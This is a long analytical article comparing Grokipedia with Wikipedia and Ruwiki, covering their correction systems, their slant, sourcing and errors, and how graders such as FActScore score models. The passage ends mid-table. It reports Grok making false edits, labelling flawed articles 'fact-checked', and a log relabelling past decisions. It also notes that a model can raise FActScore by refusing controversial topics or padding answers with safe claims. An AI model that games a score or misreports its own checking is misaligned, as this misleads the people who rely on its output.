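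Grok also reviews its own suggestions. In February 2026 the Tow Center reported in CJR that Grok was making more than three quarters of all suggestions. It accepted about two thirds of its own and 70% of those from humans. It once proposed adding that Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had refused an interview with a Fox News host, then rejected the idea as a minor interpersonal conflict. But a model that reviews its own work is a poor substitute for a second editor, because whatever caused it to make an error may also cause it to miss the error in review. On 31 January, a day after the release of a batch of files on Jeffrey Epstein, Grok suggested adding to Musk's entry that the files had never mentioned him, although the new batch mentioned him several times.

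How far Musk controls individual articles is unclear. The New York Times found that he had previously adjusted the Grok chatbot's answers case by case, but that doesn't show that he did the same in the encyclopedia. In *With Grokipedia, Top-Down Control of Knowledge Is New Again*, McGrady (2025) sees the project as a return to an older kind of reference work, controlled from the top. He later told CJR that it was "unambiguously one person's encyclopedia project". Whatever Musk's role in individual articles, his company owns the model, the site and the log, and no outside body can reverse its decisions.

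Sanger, who might have been expected to welcome a rival to Wikipedia, also criticized *Grokipedia*. In his review of the first version, he traced several errors about himself to bad sources. He thought the program lacked the human judgment needed to second-guess a source, especially when sources conflict, as they do on contested facts.

### The freeze of 2026

For more than five months of 2026, Grokipedia's correction system did nothing. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, first noticed suggestions that had been waiting for over six weeks. To check whether Grok was avoiding sensitive topics, they submitted a dull, indisputable fact, that SpaceX had first sold shares to the public on 12 June. Other readers had already suggested this, some of them the day after the sale, and were still waiting. In August, Gil (2026), in *Is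 Elon Musk’s Grokipedia Dead?*, reported that the SpaceX article still described the sale as upcoming. SpaceX is another of Musk's companies, so neglect explains the delay better than slant does.

The two researchers then needed a large sample of pages that people read. Grokipedia publishes no ranking by popularity, so they used its search box, which shows the most-viewed pages whose titles contain a given word. They searched for each of the 10,000 most common words in the titles of 5.9 million pages and collected over 300,000 pages. Of these, 34,519 had at least one suggested edit, for a total of 225,496 suggestions.

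The audit found no acceptance or rejection dated after late April. On the page about ChatGPT, Grok approved twelve edits on 24 April, the day they were submitted, and all later edits were still in review at the time of the audit. The same was true of the biggest political articles of both American parties and of a second-division football club, so a ban on particular topics is very unlikely. The sample favours popular pages, but that hardly matters here, because any activity would be most likely to appear on those pages.

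Grokipedia could in theory have kept changing its articles unannounced while the queue was frozen. To check, DiResta and Robertson compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April and found no changes to the body text. If those pages were a random sample, which they probably weren't, we could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all pages had changed.

By August, 13,002 suggestions in the sample were waiting for a decision. Readers had submitted about 216 a week since April, or only about 3,000 by the time of the audit, so most of the backlog was presumably older than the freeze. Spam doesn't seem to explain the stoppage. About 97% of all suggestions were tagged as factual updates, and Grok had approved or implemented 76.5% of those before the freeze. The tag describes only the kind of change proposed, not whether it is accurate, but a system overwhelmed by spam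 would more likely slow down than stop everywhere within a day or two. Grok's own suggestions, 57.8% of the total, had already stopped in stages between March and mid-April.

The audit also found that the log had changed. Each suggestion is attached to the passage that the reader highlighted, and a mass rewrite of the encyclopedia on 14 March seems to have altered many of those passages. The system then took suggestions it had accepted and changed their status to "rejected", with the message "Highlighted section not found". For the actress Prunella Scales, the Tow Center's archive shows ten approved edits from launch week. The live site now showed nine of them as rejected, although their content appeared to be in the article. This looks like a bug rather than a cover-up, but anyone who used the live log to calculate how often Grok accepts corrections would get the wrong answer. The change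 could be discovered only because the Tow Center had copied the site-wide feed of edits, which had stopped working by 5 March.

Few people were in a position to complain, since thirteen users had sent in 42.6% of all human suggestions, and one of them had sent more than 8,000. A frequent contributor wrote that someone he believed worked at xAI had acknowledged the problem but couldn't give him an update.

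Updates to Grokipedia resumed in late September. On 1 October, the Chinese technology report *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (IT之家, 2026) described version 0.3, which had a new logo and a redesigned page of live edits. In *Slopopedia lurches back*, the blogger Camestros Felapton (2026) noted that Grokipedia now listed Andy Burnham as prime minister and people who had died since April as dead, but he still found many errors on less prominent pages.

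A month later, *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026) described articles that were often out of date. Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, counted 32 errors in the article about himself. A second article merged him with a baseball manager of the same name. Both were labeled "fact-checked by Grok". He also found that Grok was good at finding details that Wikipedia lacked. Readers can again see suggestions and Grok's decisions on them.

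In December 2026 the site is still online at version 0.3. A developer who wants to rely on it should save a copy of the log and check what happened to some of the suggestions that were waiting in August. The test is worth repeating about once a month, because a developer who checked only in April would have seen the system answer within minutes.

### Conservapedia and Ruwiki

Schlafly has owned Conservapedia since he founded it in November 2006, and he can settle any dispute himself. People who want to edit must request an account, and they may lose it if their activity is 90% talk and only 10% good edits. This rule discourages long arguments over an article. The site openly states its conservative viewpoint, so developers at least know what to expect from it.

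Ruwiki's founder, Vladimir Medeyko, says it is neutral. He was the long-time director of Wikimedia RU, the association that supports Wikipedia in Russia, when he announced the project in May 2023. His successor accused him of using that position to prepare it in secret for years. Ruwiki started as a copy of the Russian Wikipedia's 1.9 million articles, without some that contradicted the Russian government's official line.

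Nobody outside the project knows for certain who funds Ruwiki. Medeyko says the money comes from wealthy private investors who share its aims, and that an agreement with them prevents him from naming them. The funding came to more than two billion roubles (over $20 million) in the first two years, and the company was still making a loss in 2025. Some journalists suspect a connection with VTB, a state-controlled bank, partly because Ruwiki's administrators edited an article in ways that suited the bank's chief executive, but that is weak evidence of who funds the encyclopedia. There is better evidence that Ruwiki pays its writers. The Russian news site Mediazona found that most edits happen on weekdays during office hours, whereas volunteers tend to edit in the evenings and at weekends too.

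The changes to Ruwiki's articles are easier to establish than its funding, because it began as a copy and anyone can compare its articles with the originals. The Economist found that the article on Kherson mentioned neither the fighting there in 2022 nor the later Russian shelling, and that the one on the Katyn massacre cast doubt on documents showing that the Soviet secret police killed the Polish officers, a fact Moscow admitted in 1990. The article on the invasion of Ukraine used the term "military operation". The Insider, an independent Russian outlet, found a smaller cut in Ruwiki's account of an airliner's emergency landing in a cornfield in 2019. Ruwiki kept the mention of the medals Putin gave the crew but removed experts' criticism of how the crew had acted. The Ukrainian group Texty found that Ruwiki had tended to replace independent Russian and Ukrainian sources in its footnotes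 with Russian state media and official websites.

These outlets are all hostile to the Kremlin and went looking for political edits, so their examples don't show how much of the other 1.9 million articles changed. Most of the articles on chemistry or French villages may well be fine. But the examples are easy to check. An auditor should compare Ruwiki with the Russian Wikipedia as it stood when Ruwiki copied it, since later differences may come from Wikipedia's own editors.

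Ruwiki's editors can correct articles quickly when they want to. In January 2024 the Russian outlet Vyorstka reported that some articles still referred to the Russian occupation of Ukrainian cities and to the disputed status of Crimea. Those references were gone within hours. Outsiders, however, have had fewer and fewer chances to make corrections. At one point in 2024 Ruwiki removed the tool for comparing two versions of an article. It then limited editing to verified accounts on 1 January 2026 and ended free editing on 22 March.

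Medeyko says that Ruwiki is independent of the government, censors nothing, and follows both Russian law and the principle of neutrality. It can't follow both when it covers the war in Ukraine, because since March 2022 Russian law has punished "false information" about the armed forces with up to 15 years in prison, and the authorities decide what is false. Ruwiki's articles could therefore follow the official line without any official contacting it. When Ruwiki contradicts Wikipedia on a subject covered by that law, this is very weak evidence that Wikipedia is wrong. If Ruwiki keeps a statement that embarrasses the Russian government, that is much stronger evidence that the statement is true.

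The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Question | Wikipedia | Grokipedia | Ruwiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes? | Volunteers, many under pseudonyms | Grok, partly from Wikipedia's text | Apparently paid staff, starting from Wikipedia's text |
| Who can correct? | Almost anyone, with limits on disputed articles | Logged-in readers suggest and Grok decides | Approved editors only |
| How fast? | At once on most pages, but errors on obscure ones can last for years | About three minutes at first, then no decisions from late April to late September 2026 | Within hours in one political case, otherwise unknown |
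| Is the record public and stable? | Yes, apart from rare removals | Public, but the system has relabelled past decisions | Partly, and the comparison tool disappeared for a time |
| Who can overrule everyone? | No single editor. Groups of editors can ban people, and the Foundation can remove pages | Musk's company | The owners, within limits that Russian law sets |

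## Comparing encyclopedias for slant, sourcing and error

In April 2019 Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, signed a law banning abortion once a doctor can detect a heartbeat. Wikipedia's article reports the signing in a neutral tone, while Grokipedia's version of the sentence opens with "A longstanding pro-life advocate". Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, use the pair as an example of political framing. Both sentences can be true, since slant is a choice of words, facts or emphasis that favours one side, whereas an error is a false statement. An article can have either without the other.

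Bad sourcing is a separate fault. PolitiFact found that Grokipedia's entry on the Canadian singer Feist copied Wikipedia's but added that her father died in May 2021, citing a 2017 article. The date may be right, but an article published four years earlier can't be evidence for it.

An experiment by Saeed and Razniewski suggests that slant can change substantially with little change in accuracy. They had three models write articles on the American civil rights movement, Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia and ancient Babylon, using neutral, left-leaning and conservative personas for each topic. The left-leaning articles on Dutch colonisation used words such as "plunder" and "dispossession" about 5.6 more times per 1,000 words than the conservative ones. But among the claims that Wikipedia could confirm or contradict, the share it supported differed by at most 3.6 percentage points between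 personas. A developer who tests only for accuracy could miss a large difference in slant.

### How much the two works differ

Most comparisons pair articles with the same title. Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles*, began with the 20,000 most-edited articles in English Wikipedia and found 17,790 of them on Grokipedia in November 2025. They scored each pair on eight measures of similarity, including shared phrases, meaning and style, and combined these into one score.

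In 34% of the pairs, the two articles closely resembled each other and averaged about 5,100 words on both sites. In the other 66% they diverged, and Grokipedia's articles averaged 8,983 words, compared with 6,915 for Wikipedia's. Grokipedia's were also much harder to read. On a standard formula, they scored at about grade 17 in American schooling, which is beyond a bachelor's degree, while Wikipedia's scored at grade 11.

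The most-edited pages are not typical, because people edit most where they disagree or where news keeps arriving. Triedman and Mantzarlis avoided this problem by collecting nearly all of Grokipedia at its launch. They cut each article into short overlapping passages and used a language model to score how close the passages were in meaning to Wikipedia's. The average similarity was 0.90 for the 56% of articles that carried a notice crediting Wikipedia and 0.77 for the rest. Of the 2,056 articles on subjects that Wikipedia's editors class as controversial, 93% lacked the notice, compared with 44% of all articles. Triedman and Mantzarlis acknowledge that changing one word can reverse the judgment in a sentence but barely alter the similarity score.

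*Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) found that Grok was more likely to rewrite Wikipedia pages with many references and pages where editors had recently been undoing one another's changes. However, the study counted every article with the licence notice as unchanged and every other article as rewritten, which is only a rough measure. Triedman and Mantzarlis found public logs of Grok's edits on articles with the notice, and the Mejia power station article copied Wikipedia without carrying it. The broad pattern is probably still right, since three teams using different methods all found the most rewriting on disputed subjects. A figure from those subjects is therefore unsuitable for a developer who wants to know how often the two works differ for an ordinary reader.

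### Twice as many sources, but fewer per word

Triedman and Mantzarlis report that Grokipedia cites almost twice as many sources as Wikipedia. Mohammadi and Yasseri report that it has fewer references for its length, about 21 per 1,000 words against Wikipedia's 35. Both can be true if Grokipedia's articles are long enough. For example, an article that grows from 1,000 words with 20 references to 4,000 words with 40 has twice as many references but half as many per word.

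Length explains only part of the gap, though. Multiplying Mohammadi and Yasseri's average article lengths by their average reference densities gives roughly 220 references per article on Wikipedia and 160 on Grokipedia, so Grokipedia also has fewer references in total on these pages. Even among closely similar pairs of equal length, Wikipedia has 34 references per 1,000 words and Grokipedia has 21.

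The rest of the difference comes from the choice of articles. Triedman and Mantzarlis's figures imply that an average Grokipedia article had about 50 citations at launch, and the matching Wikipedia article a little over 25. The most-edited Wikipedia pages have several times that number, probably because each dispute adds footnotes. Grokipedia seems to add references to articles that have few on Wikipedia and drop them from articles that have many. The two teams may also have counted repeated footnotes differently, so these totals are approximate.

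Neither count is much use to an auditor. Grok added a useless citation to the Feist entry, which would have raised the entry's score on both. A better measure is the share of statements that the cited source supports.

### What kinds of sources they cite

Grokipedia relies less on journalism than Wikipedia does. Of the 100 websites Grokipedia cited most at launch, Triedman and Mantzarlis classed 29 as mainstream news outlets and 19 as academic, while Wikipedia's top 100 had 40 news outlets and only two academic sites. Social networks and other sites that publish users' posts supplied 2.8% of Grokipedia's citations from within its top 100, and 1.5% of Wikipedia's.

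Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *Epistemic Substitution*, asked whether the two works rely on the same kinds of authority. *Is Grokipedia Right-Leaning?* (Eibl, Coppolillo and colleagues, 2026) summarises them as finding that Grokipedia relied more on user-written material and less on peer-reviewed research. The first finding agrees with the launch data, but the second seems not to. The disagreement may come from what each team counted, since an academic website such as ResearchGate also hosts papers that no journal has reviewed.

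Triedman and Mantzarlis first judged source quality using Wikipedia editors' ratings of outlets. Sources rated "generally reliable" made up 12.7% of citations on Wikipedia and 7.7% on Grokipedia, while those rated "generally unreliable" made up 2.9% on Wikipedia and 5.4% on Grokipedia. At least one blacklisted site was cited in 0.6% of Wikipedia articles and 5.5% of Grokipedia articles. That ninefold difference is partly due to the number of citations, since an article with twice as many has more chances to include a blacklisted site. As a share of all citations, blacklisted sites were less than four times as common on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia.

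Wikipedia was bound to do well on this test, because its own editors wrote the list and try to follow it. Triedman and Mantzarlis therefore repeated the comparison with reliability scores that other researchers had built from several sets of expert ratings. Domains with very low scores received 0.03% of Grokipedia's citations, three times their share on Wikipedia. Those citations included 42 of the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront and 34 of Infowars, neither of which Wikipedia cited. Neither list rates most of the sources the two encyclopedias use, so the results leave out the majority of citations.

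Grokipedia also cited about 1,050 conversations between X users and the Grok chatbot, which is circular sourcing because the same company produces Grok and Grokipedia. In one conversation, a user asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on Guy Verhofstadt, a former prime minister of Belgium. Grok replied with a list it described as partly solid and partly speculative, and Grokipedia cited the conversation in its article on him.

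Mohammadi and Yasseri measured the political leaning of the news outlets cited by Wikipedia and Grokipedia. They assigned each outlet a published bias score, averaged the scores for each article, and subtracted Wikipedia's average from Grokipedia's. Where the two versions of an article were very similar, the difference was near zero. Where they diverged, Grokipedia's sources were further right on average, although many individual articles moved left and the most-cited outlets still leaned left overall. The shift was strongest in articles on religion, history, and literature and art.

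The bias scores are based on outlets' audiences on social media, so an outlet that liberals share counts as a left-leaning source even when an article cites it only for a football result. An article that cites an outlet to criticise it also counts the same as one that relies on it. And a rightward shift in the scores doesn't show which encyclopedia's choice of sources is better, since someone who thinks Wikipedia's editors unfairly exclude conservative outlets would call the shift a correction.

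### Slant in the text

Hadad and colleagues used a program to extract who did what to whom from the two works' articles on American politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories, and found largely the same networks of people and actions in both. The articles' opening sections were also broadly similar, but on some topics Grokipedia differed in how much praise and language about conflict it used. This kind of slant is hard to detect by comparing facts.

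Eibl and colleagues tried to detect political slant by classifying every sentence in both encyclopedias' articles on abortion, cannabis legalisation, climate change, gender identity, gun control and immigration. They used a program trained on about 360,000 newspaper articles to separate left from right. Most articles in both encyclopedias scored as left-leaning, but Grokipedia scored further right on all six topics. It also placed right-leaning sentences nearer the top of the page, where more people read them.

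Twelve articles are a very small sample, and the program classifies slant oddly. It labelled a Grokipedia sentence left-leaning for giving the number of people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School and mentioning the calls for federal action that followed. A sentence about the Czech Republic adding armed self-defence to its charter of rights was labelled right-leaning, though both sentences report facts. The program presumably learned which facts left-wing and right-wing newspapers tend to print. That is useful for studying emphasis, but an article that included every relevant fact would contain plenty of sentences with each label.

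#### Four AI judges

Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, asked AI models to judge whole articles. Their sample was 1,394 people who had served in national governments between 2016 and 2023, had a long enough article in both encyclopedias, and passed identity checks. They assigned each politician their party's scores on nine dimensions, including economic policy, immigration and LGBT equality, from a dataset coded by political scientists. Four models then rated each article on a five-point scale, from strongly biased against its subject to strongly biased in favour. On average, the models rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles and 29.7% of Wikipedia's as biased to some degree, more often in the subject's favour than against.

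| Judge | Grokipedia articles rated neutral | Wikipedia articles rated neutral | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.2% | 34.7% | 19.5 |
| Grok-4 | 65.6% | 70.0% | 4.4 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 79.2% | 86.7% | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.2% | 89.7% | 5.5 |
| **Average** | **61.0%** | **70.3%** | **9.2** |

All four judges favoured Wikipedia, but they applied very different standards of neutrality. Without Claude, the average difference would fall from 9.2 points to 5.8. Anyone who quotes the 39% should name the judges, since using only Claude would have given about 85% and using only DeepSeek about 16%.

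Grokipedia's articles were more favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties and less favourable to those whose parties support LGBT equality. Wikipedia's were slightly more favourable to politicians from parties that support LGBT equality and immigration. Economic ideology had no clear effect on how favourable Wikipedia's articles were. The ideology scores are for parties, so they will be wrong for a politician who disagrees with his or her own party.

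Several studies have found that most leading AI models are left of centre, so a model used as a judge may miss a slant it shares. Vlahos and colleagues included Grok partly for this reason, and point out that even Grok rated its own encyclopedia as the more biased. They conclude that the pattern comes from the articles and not the judges. That goes a little too far, because tests of Grok's own politics have given conflicting results, and all four models probably learned what an encyclopedia should sound like from Wikipedia. The definition of neutrality in the judges' instructions also came from Wikipedia's policy, although removing it left 86% of the ratings unchanged in a test on 100 pairs. The study most needs human ratings of a few hundred of the same articles, from people with different politics.

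#### Biographies of American politicians

Koch and Posztos compared Grokipedia's and Wikipedia's biographies of 1,162 American politicians in February 2026 and of 1,614 in November. For each sentence, their program estimated the probability that its author supports conservatives and the probability that its author supports liberals. They subtracted the liberal probability from the conservative one and averaged the differences over each article. In February, Grokipedia's biography was further right than Wikipedia's for 89% of Republicans but only 53% of Democrats, whose average hardly changed.

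Party mattered less than ideology. Koch and Posztos had left–right scores for 1,022 politicians who had served in Congress, calculated from their votes on a scale from about −1 to 1. In November, Grokipedia placed a politician to the right of where Wikipedia did by roughly 0.067 plus 0.227 times that score, with a negative result meaning a shift to the left. By this formula, Grokipedia moves a Republican at 0.5 to the right by 0.18, leaves a Democrat at −0.3 about where Wikipedia had them, and moves a Democrat at −0.6 to the left by 0.07. Republicans in races where Elon Musk's political committee had spent heavily showed no clear extra shift, but there were only 27 of them.

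Koch and Posztos admit that the program can't distinguish an author who takes a side from one who describes a politician's positions. An article that lists every conservative bill a senator sponsored will sound conservative even if its author is fair. Wikipedia's articles also sound more conservative as their subjects do, but at about half Grokipedia's rate. Grokipedia's rate may therefore be higher partly because its articles contain more words about policy.

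This may also explain why the two studies of politicians seem to disagree about liberals. An article can sound liberal because it describes a liberal's positions at length, yet still treat the person harshly. Triedman and Mantzarlis noticed that Grokipedia's introduction to Representative Pramila Jayapal, a progressive Democrat, mentioned the backlash after she called Israel a "racist state". The difference in samples also matters, since Vlahos and colleagues studied politicians from around the world.

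All these results may also be out of date. Vlahos and colleagues found that the average Grokipedia article in their sample shrank from about 15,500 words in version 0.1 to 6,500 in version 0.2, so figures from the launch may no longer hold. But Koch and Posztos's second set of articles dates from after the release of version 0.3, and the shifts for politicians who appeared in both sets were almost the same as in February.

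### Errors

Far fewer people have checked whether the two works are accurate. In the largest test of Grokipedia's accuracy, Saeed and Razniewski took 1,000 of its articles in February 2026, on subjects with heavily edited Wikipedia pages, and graded them the same way as the articles their models wrote. Wikipedia supported 79.1% of the claims, contradicted 1.8% and neither supported nor contradicted the rest. When they blocked Wikipedia and used a selection of other websites, those sites supported 73.4% of the claims and contradicted 1.7%.

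The test did not check Wikipedia's own articles against those websites, so it can't show which encyclopedia is more accurate. Checking Grokipedia against Wikipedia also counts it as a mistake when Grokipedia corrects a Wikipedia error. The "refuted" verdicts were the least dependable. In a check on other articles, a human reviewer agreed with 82% of the "refuted" verdicts based on Wikipedia and 70% of those based on the web.

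Saeed and Razniewski stress that articles GPT-5-mini wrote from memory on the same subjects did better, with 0.8% of their claims contradicted by Wikipedia. But those articles were less than a third as long as Grokipedia's, and a shorter article probably covers better-known facts.

Adair checked the entries about himself in more depth. The Grokipedia article in which he counted 32 errors is 5,600 words long, explains PolitiFact's rating scale eight times and gives his academic title four times. Only seven of the errors were hallucinations, details that Grok seemed to have made up, such as an award from Manhattan College. He gave up counting the errors in the article that merges him with the baseball manager Marion Danne "Bill" Adair, who died in 2002. That article describes a man who spent 19 years in the minor leagues, managed the Chicago White Sox briefly in 1970, went to Arizona State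 University, and then founded PolitiFact.

Adair found no errors in Wikipedia's 700-word article about him. Length doesn't easily explain the difference between the two encyclopedias, because at Grokipedia's error rate an article that long would contain about four errors. But Wikipedia's article dwelt on trivial events, underplayed larger ones and included no criticism of his work. He thinks Wikipedia's editors could use AI to look for the kind of obscure details that Grokipedia had found and Wikipedia lacked.

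Adair knows his own life better than any outside checker, and fact-checking is his profession. But he is one person, he knew which encyclopedia he was reading, and PolitiFact had already criticised Grokipedia. A journalist with a common name may also be an unusually hard case. His finding is good evidence that Grokipedia can merge two people into one entry and label it fact-checked, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

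Choice of sources can cause errors without any political motive. Steven Pruitt, who has made more edits to the English Wikipedia than anyone else, told the journalist Stephen Harrison that Grokipedia listed a job he had left more than a year earlier. Harrison explains in *Nine Based Takes on Grokipedia* that the job was still on Pruitt's LinkedIn page, which Pruitt is lazy about updating. Emily St John Mandel had the opposite problem with Wikipedia, whose editors wouldn't take her own word that she was divorced. No rule about self-published sources would have been right in both cases, so an auditor has to measure how often each encyclopedia's rule fails.

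### How to run a blind accuracy test

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a blind, claim-by-claim comparison of Wikipedia's accuracy with Grokipedia's. One older model for such a comparison is a 2005 study by the journal Nature, which sent experts pairs of science articles from Wikipedia and Britannica without saying which was which. The experts found about four inaccuracies per article in Wikipedia and three in Britannica.

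Research on medicines shows why a test should score omissions separately from false statements: a reference work can contain few errors and still leave out a lot. *Accuracy and Completeness of Drug Information in Wikipedia* (2014) compared entries on 100 drugs in the German Wikipedia with pharmacology textbooks. The entries were 99.7% accurate but only 83.8% complete. *Wikipedia: A Key Tool for Global Public Health Promotion* describes another test, in which Wikipedia had answers to 40% of a set of questions about drugs, while the professional reference Medscape had answers to 82.5%. Wikipedia again had few factual errors.

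A team with a moderate budget could compare the two encyclopedias as follows.

1. Save both works on the same day and draw 300 subjects at random from those that both cover. Include the near-copies, since readers see them too, but report the articles that diverge separately. Draw another 300 from politics if the purpose is to study contested facts.
2. Have a program split each article into atomic facts and pick five at random. A person or model who chose the facts would tend to pick prominent ones, which are more likely to be right.
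3. Rewrite all the statements in the same plain style, remove the citations and shuffle them. The people who do this should not check any statements themselves.
4. Give each statement to two checkers, who work separately and look for a primary source, such as a court record, an election return or a company filing. They may not use either encyclopedia or anything that copied from one. They mark the statement true, false, out of date or impossible to settle, and a third checker decides where they differ.
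5. Ask the checkers to guess which encyclopedia each statement came from. If they are right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed.
6. Reveal the sources. For every statement, record whether the encyclopedia's own citation supports it, and for every false one, record which political side it helps, if any.

The "out of date" mark matters because mistakes left over from Grokipedia's freeze in 2026 may disappear sooner than others. The last step connects error with slant, because a developer should worry if an encyclopedia's false statements about politicians mostly damage one party, even if there are few of them.

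To measure omissions, someone who has read neither article should list the facts an entry ought to contain. For a politician, these might be offices held, election results, major votes and any criminal convictions. Checkers then look for each fact in both articles.

The number of statements depends on how small a difference the team wants to detect. Suppose that 2% of Wikipedia's statements and 4% of Grokipedia's are false (both figures are invented). With n statements from each work, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

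1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98 / n + 0.04 × 0.96 / n).

With 400 statements from each encyclopedia, the margin of error is 2.4 percentage points, larger than the two-point difference. With 1,500 from each (five statements from each of 300 articles), it falls to 1.2 points.

That is slightly optimistic, because errors cluster. If an article has merged two people, several of its five statements will probably be wrong together. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the squared margin by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of statements per article and r is the correlation between statements in the same article. If r is 0.1, the margin becomes 1.4 points. The team would then report a difference of 2 points, give or take 1.4, and could say with reasonable confidence that Grokipedia was less accurate. Checking the same number of statements by taking ten from each of 150 articles would widen the margin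 to 1.7 points, so adding articles is better than taking more statements from each.

Checking 3,000 statements twice would take 1,000 hours at ten minutes per check. AI models could shorten this by finding the documents, as long as a person reads the passage that settles each statement. Some statements will be impossible to settle, and the team should report the result with all of them counted as true and again with all of them counted as false. If a fifth of the statements can't be settled, the range between the two results will be far wider than the margin of error, and checking the same statements further would help more than enlarging the sample.

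## Scoring a model when reference works disagree

A blind test of two encyclopedias would show how often each is wrong, but few developers will wait for such a test before they grade a model. Some programs that grade long answers count how many of the model's statements are supported by a single work, such as Wikipedia. This does little harm if any other work would rank the models in the same order. Sometimes another work would rank them differently, and a developer can work out in advance when that could happen.

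### FActScore and its assumptions

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, introduced the best-known grader of this kind. FActScore asks a model for a short biography of each person on a list, splits every biography into atomic facts, and checks each fact against a chosen knowledge source. For one response,

f = (atomic facts that the source supports) ÷ (all atomic facts in the response),

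and the model's FActScore is the average of f over all the prompts that it answers.

FActScore averages over responses, giving each the same weight whatever its length. If the source supports 9 of 10 facts in one biography and 30 of 50 in another, the model's score is the average of 90% and 60%, or 75%, although the source supports only 65% of the 60 facts. Refusals don't count, so a model can keep a high score by declining to write about anyone controversial, or by writing only a few safe facts. Min and colleagues recommend publishing the refusal rate and the average number of facts next to the score.

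In the original tests, human checkers scored InstructGPT at 42.5%, ChatGPT at 58.3% and the search-based PerplexityAI at 71.5%, using English Wikipedia as the source. Those models are long obsolete, so the figures are only of historical interest.

Min and colleagues thought that whether a statement counts as true should depend on a source its readers trust, so they let the user choose the source and did not present the score as a measure of truth. A reader who trusts Grokipedia could use it in the formula instead of Wikipedia. The formula does make three assumptions.

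1. Nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a given fact.
2. Every fact is equally important.
3. The pieces of information in the source neither conflict nor overlap.

If the source is Wikipedia alone, a disagreement with another encyclopedia breaks none of these. Wikipedia clearly supports August 8 as Jimmy Wales's birthday, even though Britannica gave August 7. The dispute is then over which source to use, which the formula takes as given.

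Pooling the two encyclopedias to be fair would break the third assumption. It would also break the first, because a grader who finds August 7 in one passage and August 8 in another has no rule for deciding which date the pool supports. FActScore's automatic version searches the source for the five most relevant passages and shows them to a grading model, so the verdict could depend on which encyclopedia's passages rank higher. If one work copied the other, duplicate passages could fill several of the five places. Min and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not suit debatable facts or sources that often conflict.

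The second assumption was doubtful even without a rival encyclopedia, but it matters more when facts are contested. ChatGPT's biographies in the original tests averaged about 35 facts, so taking the wrong side on whether a general ordered a massacre would take about 3% off that biography's score, the same as a wrong graduation year. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, had people label the importance of 1,913 claims from AI answers to Japanese questions. Only a quarter of the claims directly answered the question, and all six models tested were worse at checking those than at checking the supporting details.

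Weighting all claims equally also rewards padding. Amatya and colleagues found that when one training method rewarded a model for any supported claim, 36% of the biographies it produced contained claims irrelevant to the prompt. A model can likewise lower its share of contested claims by adding thirty safe claims to one contested claim.

### A ranking that reverses

Suppose that two models each state 100 facts, and that a developer checks them all against two encyclopedias. The figures are invented.

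| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that both works support | 68 | 72 |
| Facts that only the first supports | 18 | 4 |
| Facts that only the second supports | 2 | 16 |
| Facts that neither supports | 12 | 8 |
| **Score by the first work** | **86%** | **76%** |
| **Score by the second work** | **70%** | **88%** |
| **Score on the 80 uncontested facts** | **85%** | **90%** |

Each model states 20 contested facts. Model A scores 10 points higher when graded against the first encyclopedia, and model B scores 18 points higher when graded against the second. B is better on the facts the encyclopedias agree on. A developer who used only the first encyclopedia would choose A and have no sign that anything was wrong.

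It is possible to calculate how large a lead must be to survive a change of source. Write b for the share of a model's facts that both works support, p for the share that only the first supports, and q for the share that only the second supports. The model scores b + p by the first work and b + q by the second, and its contested share is c = p + q. By the first work, A leads B by

L₁ = (b_A + p_A) − (b_B + p_B),

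and by the second work it leads by

L₂ = (b_A + q_A) − (b_B + q_B).

Subtracting one from the other removes everything that both works support:

L₁ − L₂ = (p_A − q_A) − (p_B − q_B).

For any model, p − q lies between −c and c, so L₁ − L₂ can be at most c_A + c_B. If L₁, A's lead by the first work, is larger than the sum of the two contested shares, then L₂ is above zero and A also leads by the second work.

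In the example, the contested shares add up to 40 points, which is more than enough that they could reverse A's 10-point lead. The actual change is 16 − (−12) = 28 points, which turns the lead into an 18-point deficit.

The rule is cautious, because the full swing happens only if, on the contested facts, one model always matches the first work and the other always matches the second. It is for a developer who knows roughly how many facts are contested but hasn't graded the models against the second work. A developer who has can compare the scores directly. FActScore averages scores over responses, so the developer should average the contested shares the same way.

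The rule also doesn't account for chance. With only 100 facts from each model, A's 10-point lead has a margin of error of about 11 points, so it might disappear with a new set of prompts, even if the encyclopedia stays the same. The lead should exceed the contested shares by at least the margin of error.

Two models tested on the same questions face the same contested items, so a lead of more than twice the contested share holds however those items are scored. If 57 of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions were contested, any lead above 2.6 points would hold. In FACTS Parametric, Wikipedia must support every answer, and nobody can estimate the contested share without looking up the answers in a second work.

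Real rankings have changed in this way, as when Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web. Changing the grading program can also change a ranking, even if the source stays the same. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) reprints two sets of FActScore results for the same biographies, both based on Wikipedia. GPT-4 beats ChatGPT by 73.1% to 71.6% with one automatic grader and loses by 59.9% to 60.4% with the other. The two graders' scores correlate at 0.99 across all the models, but that helps little in choosing between two models this close. By the rule above, GPT-4, which leads by 1.5 points with the first grader, would be certain to stay ahead under a different encyclopedia only if the two models' contested shares totaled less than 1.5 points.

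### Four repairs

#### Dropping the contested items

If the developer in the example drops the contested facts, B wins 90% to 85%. Google did something similar when it turned SimpleQA into SimpleQA Verified (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025). Google first cut the 4,326 questions to 1,218, mainly by removing near-duplicates, questions whose sources restrict AI crawlers, and surplus questions of common types. It then used several models with search tools to look for conflicts between the sources for each remaining question.

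| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's score |
|---|---|---|
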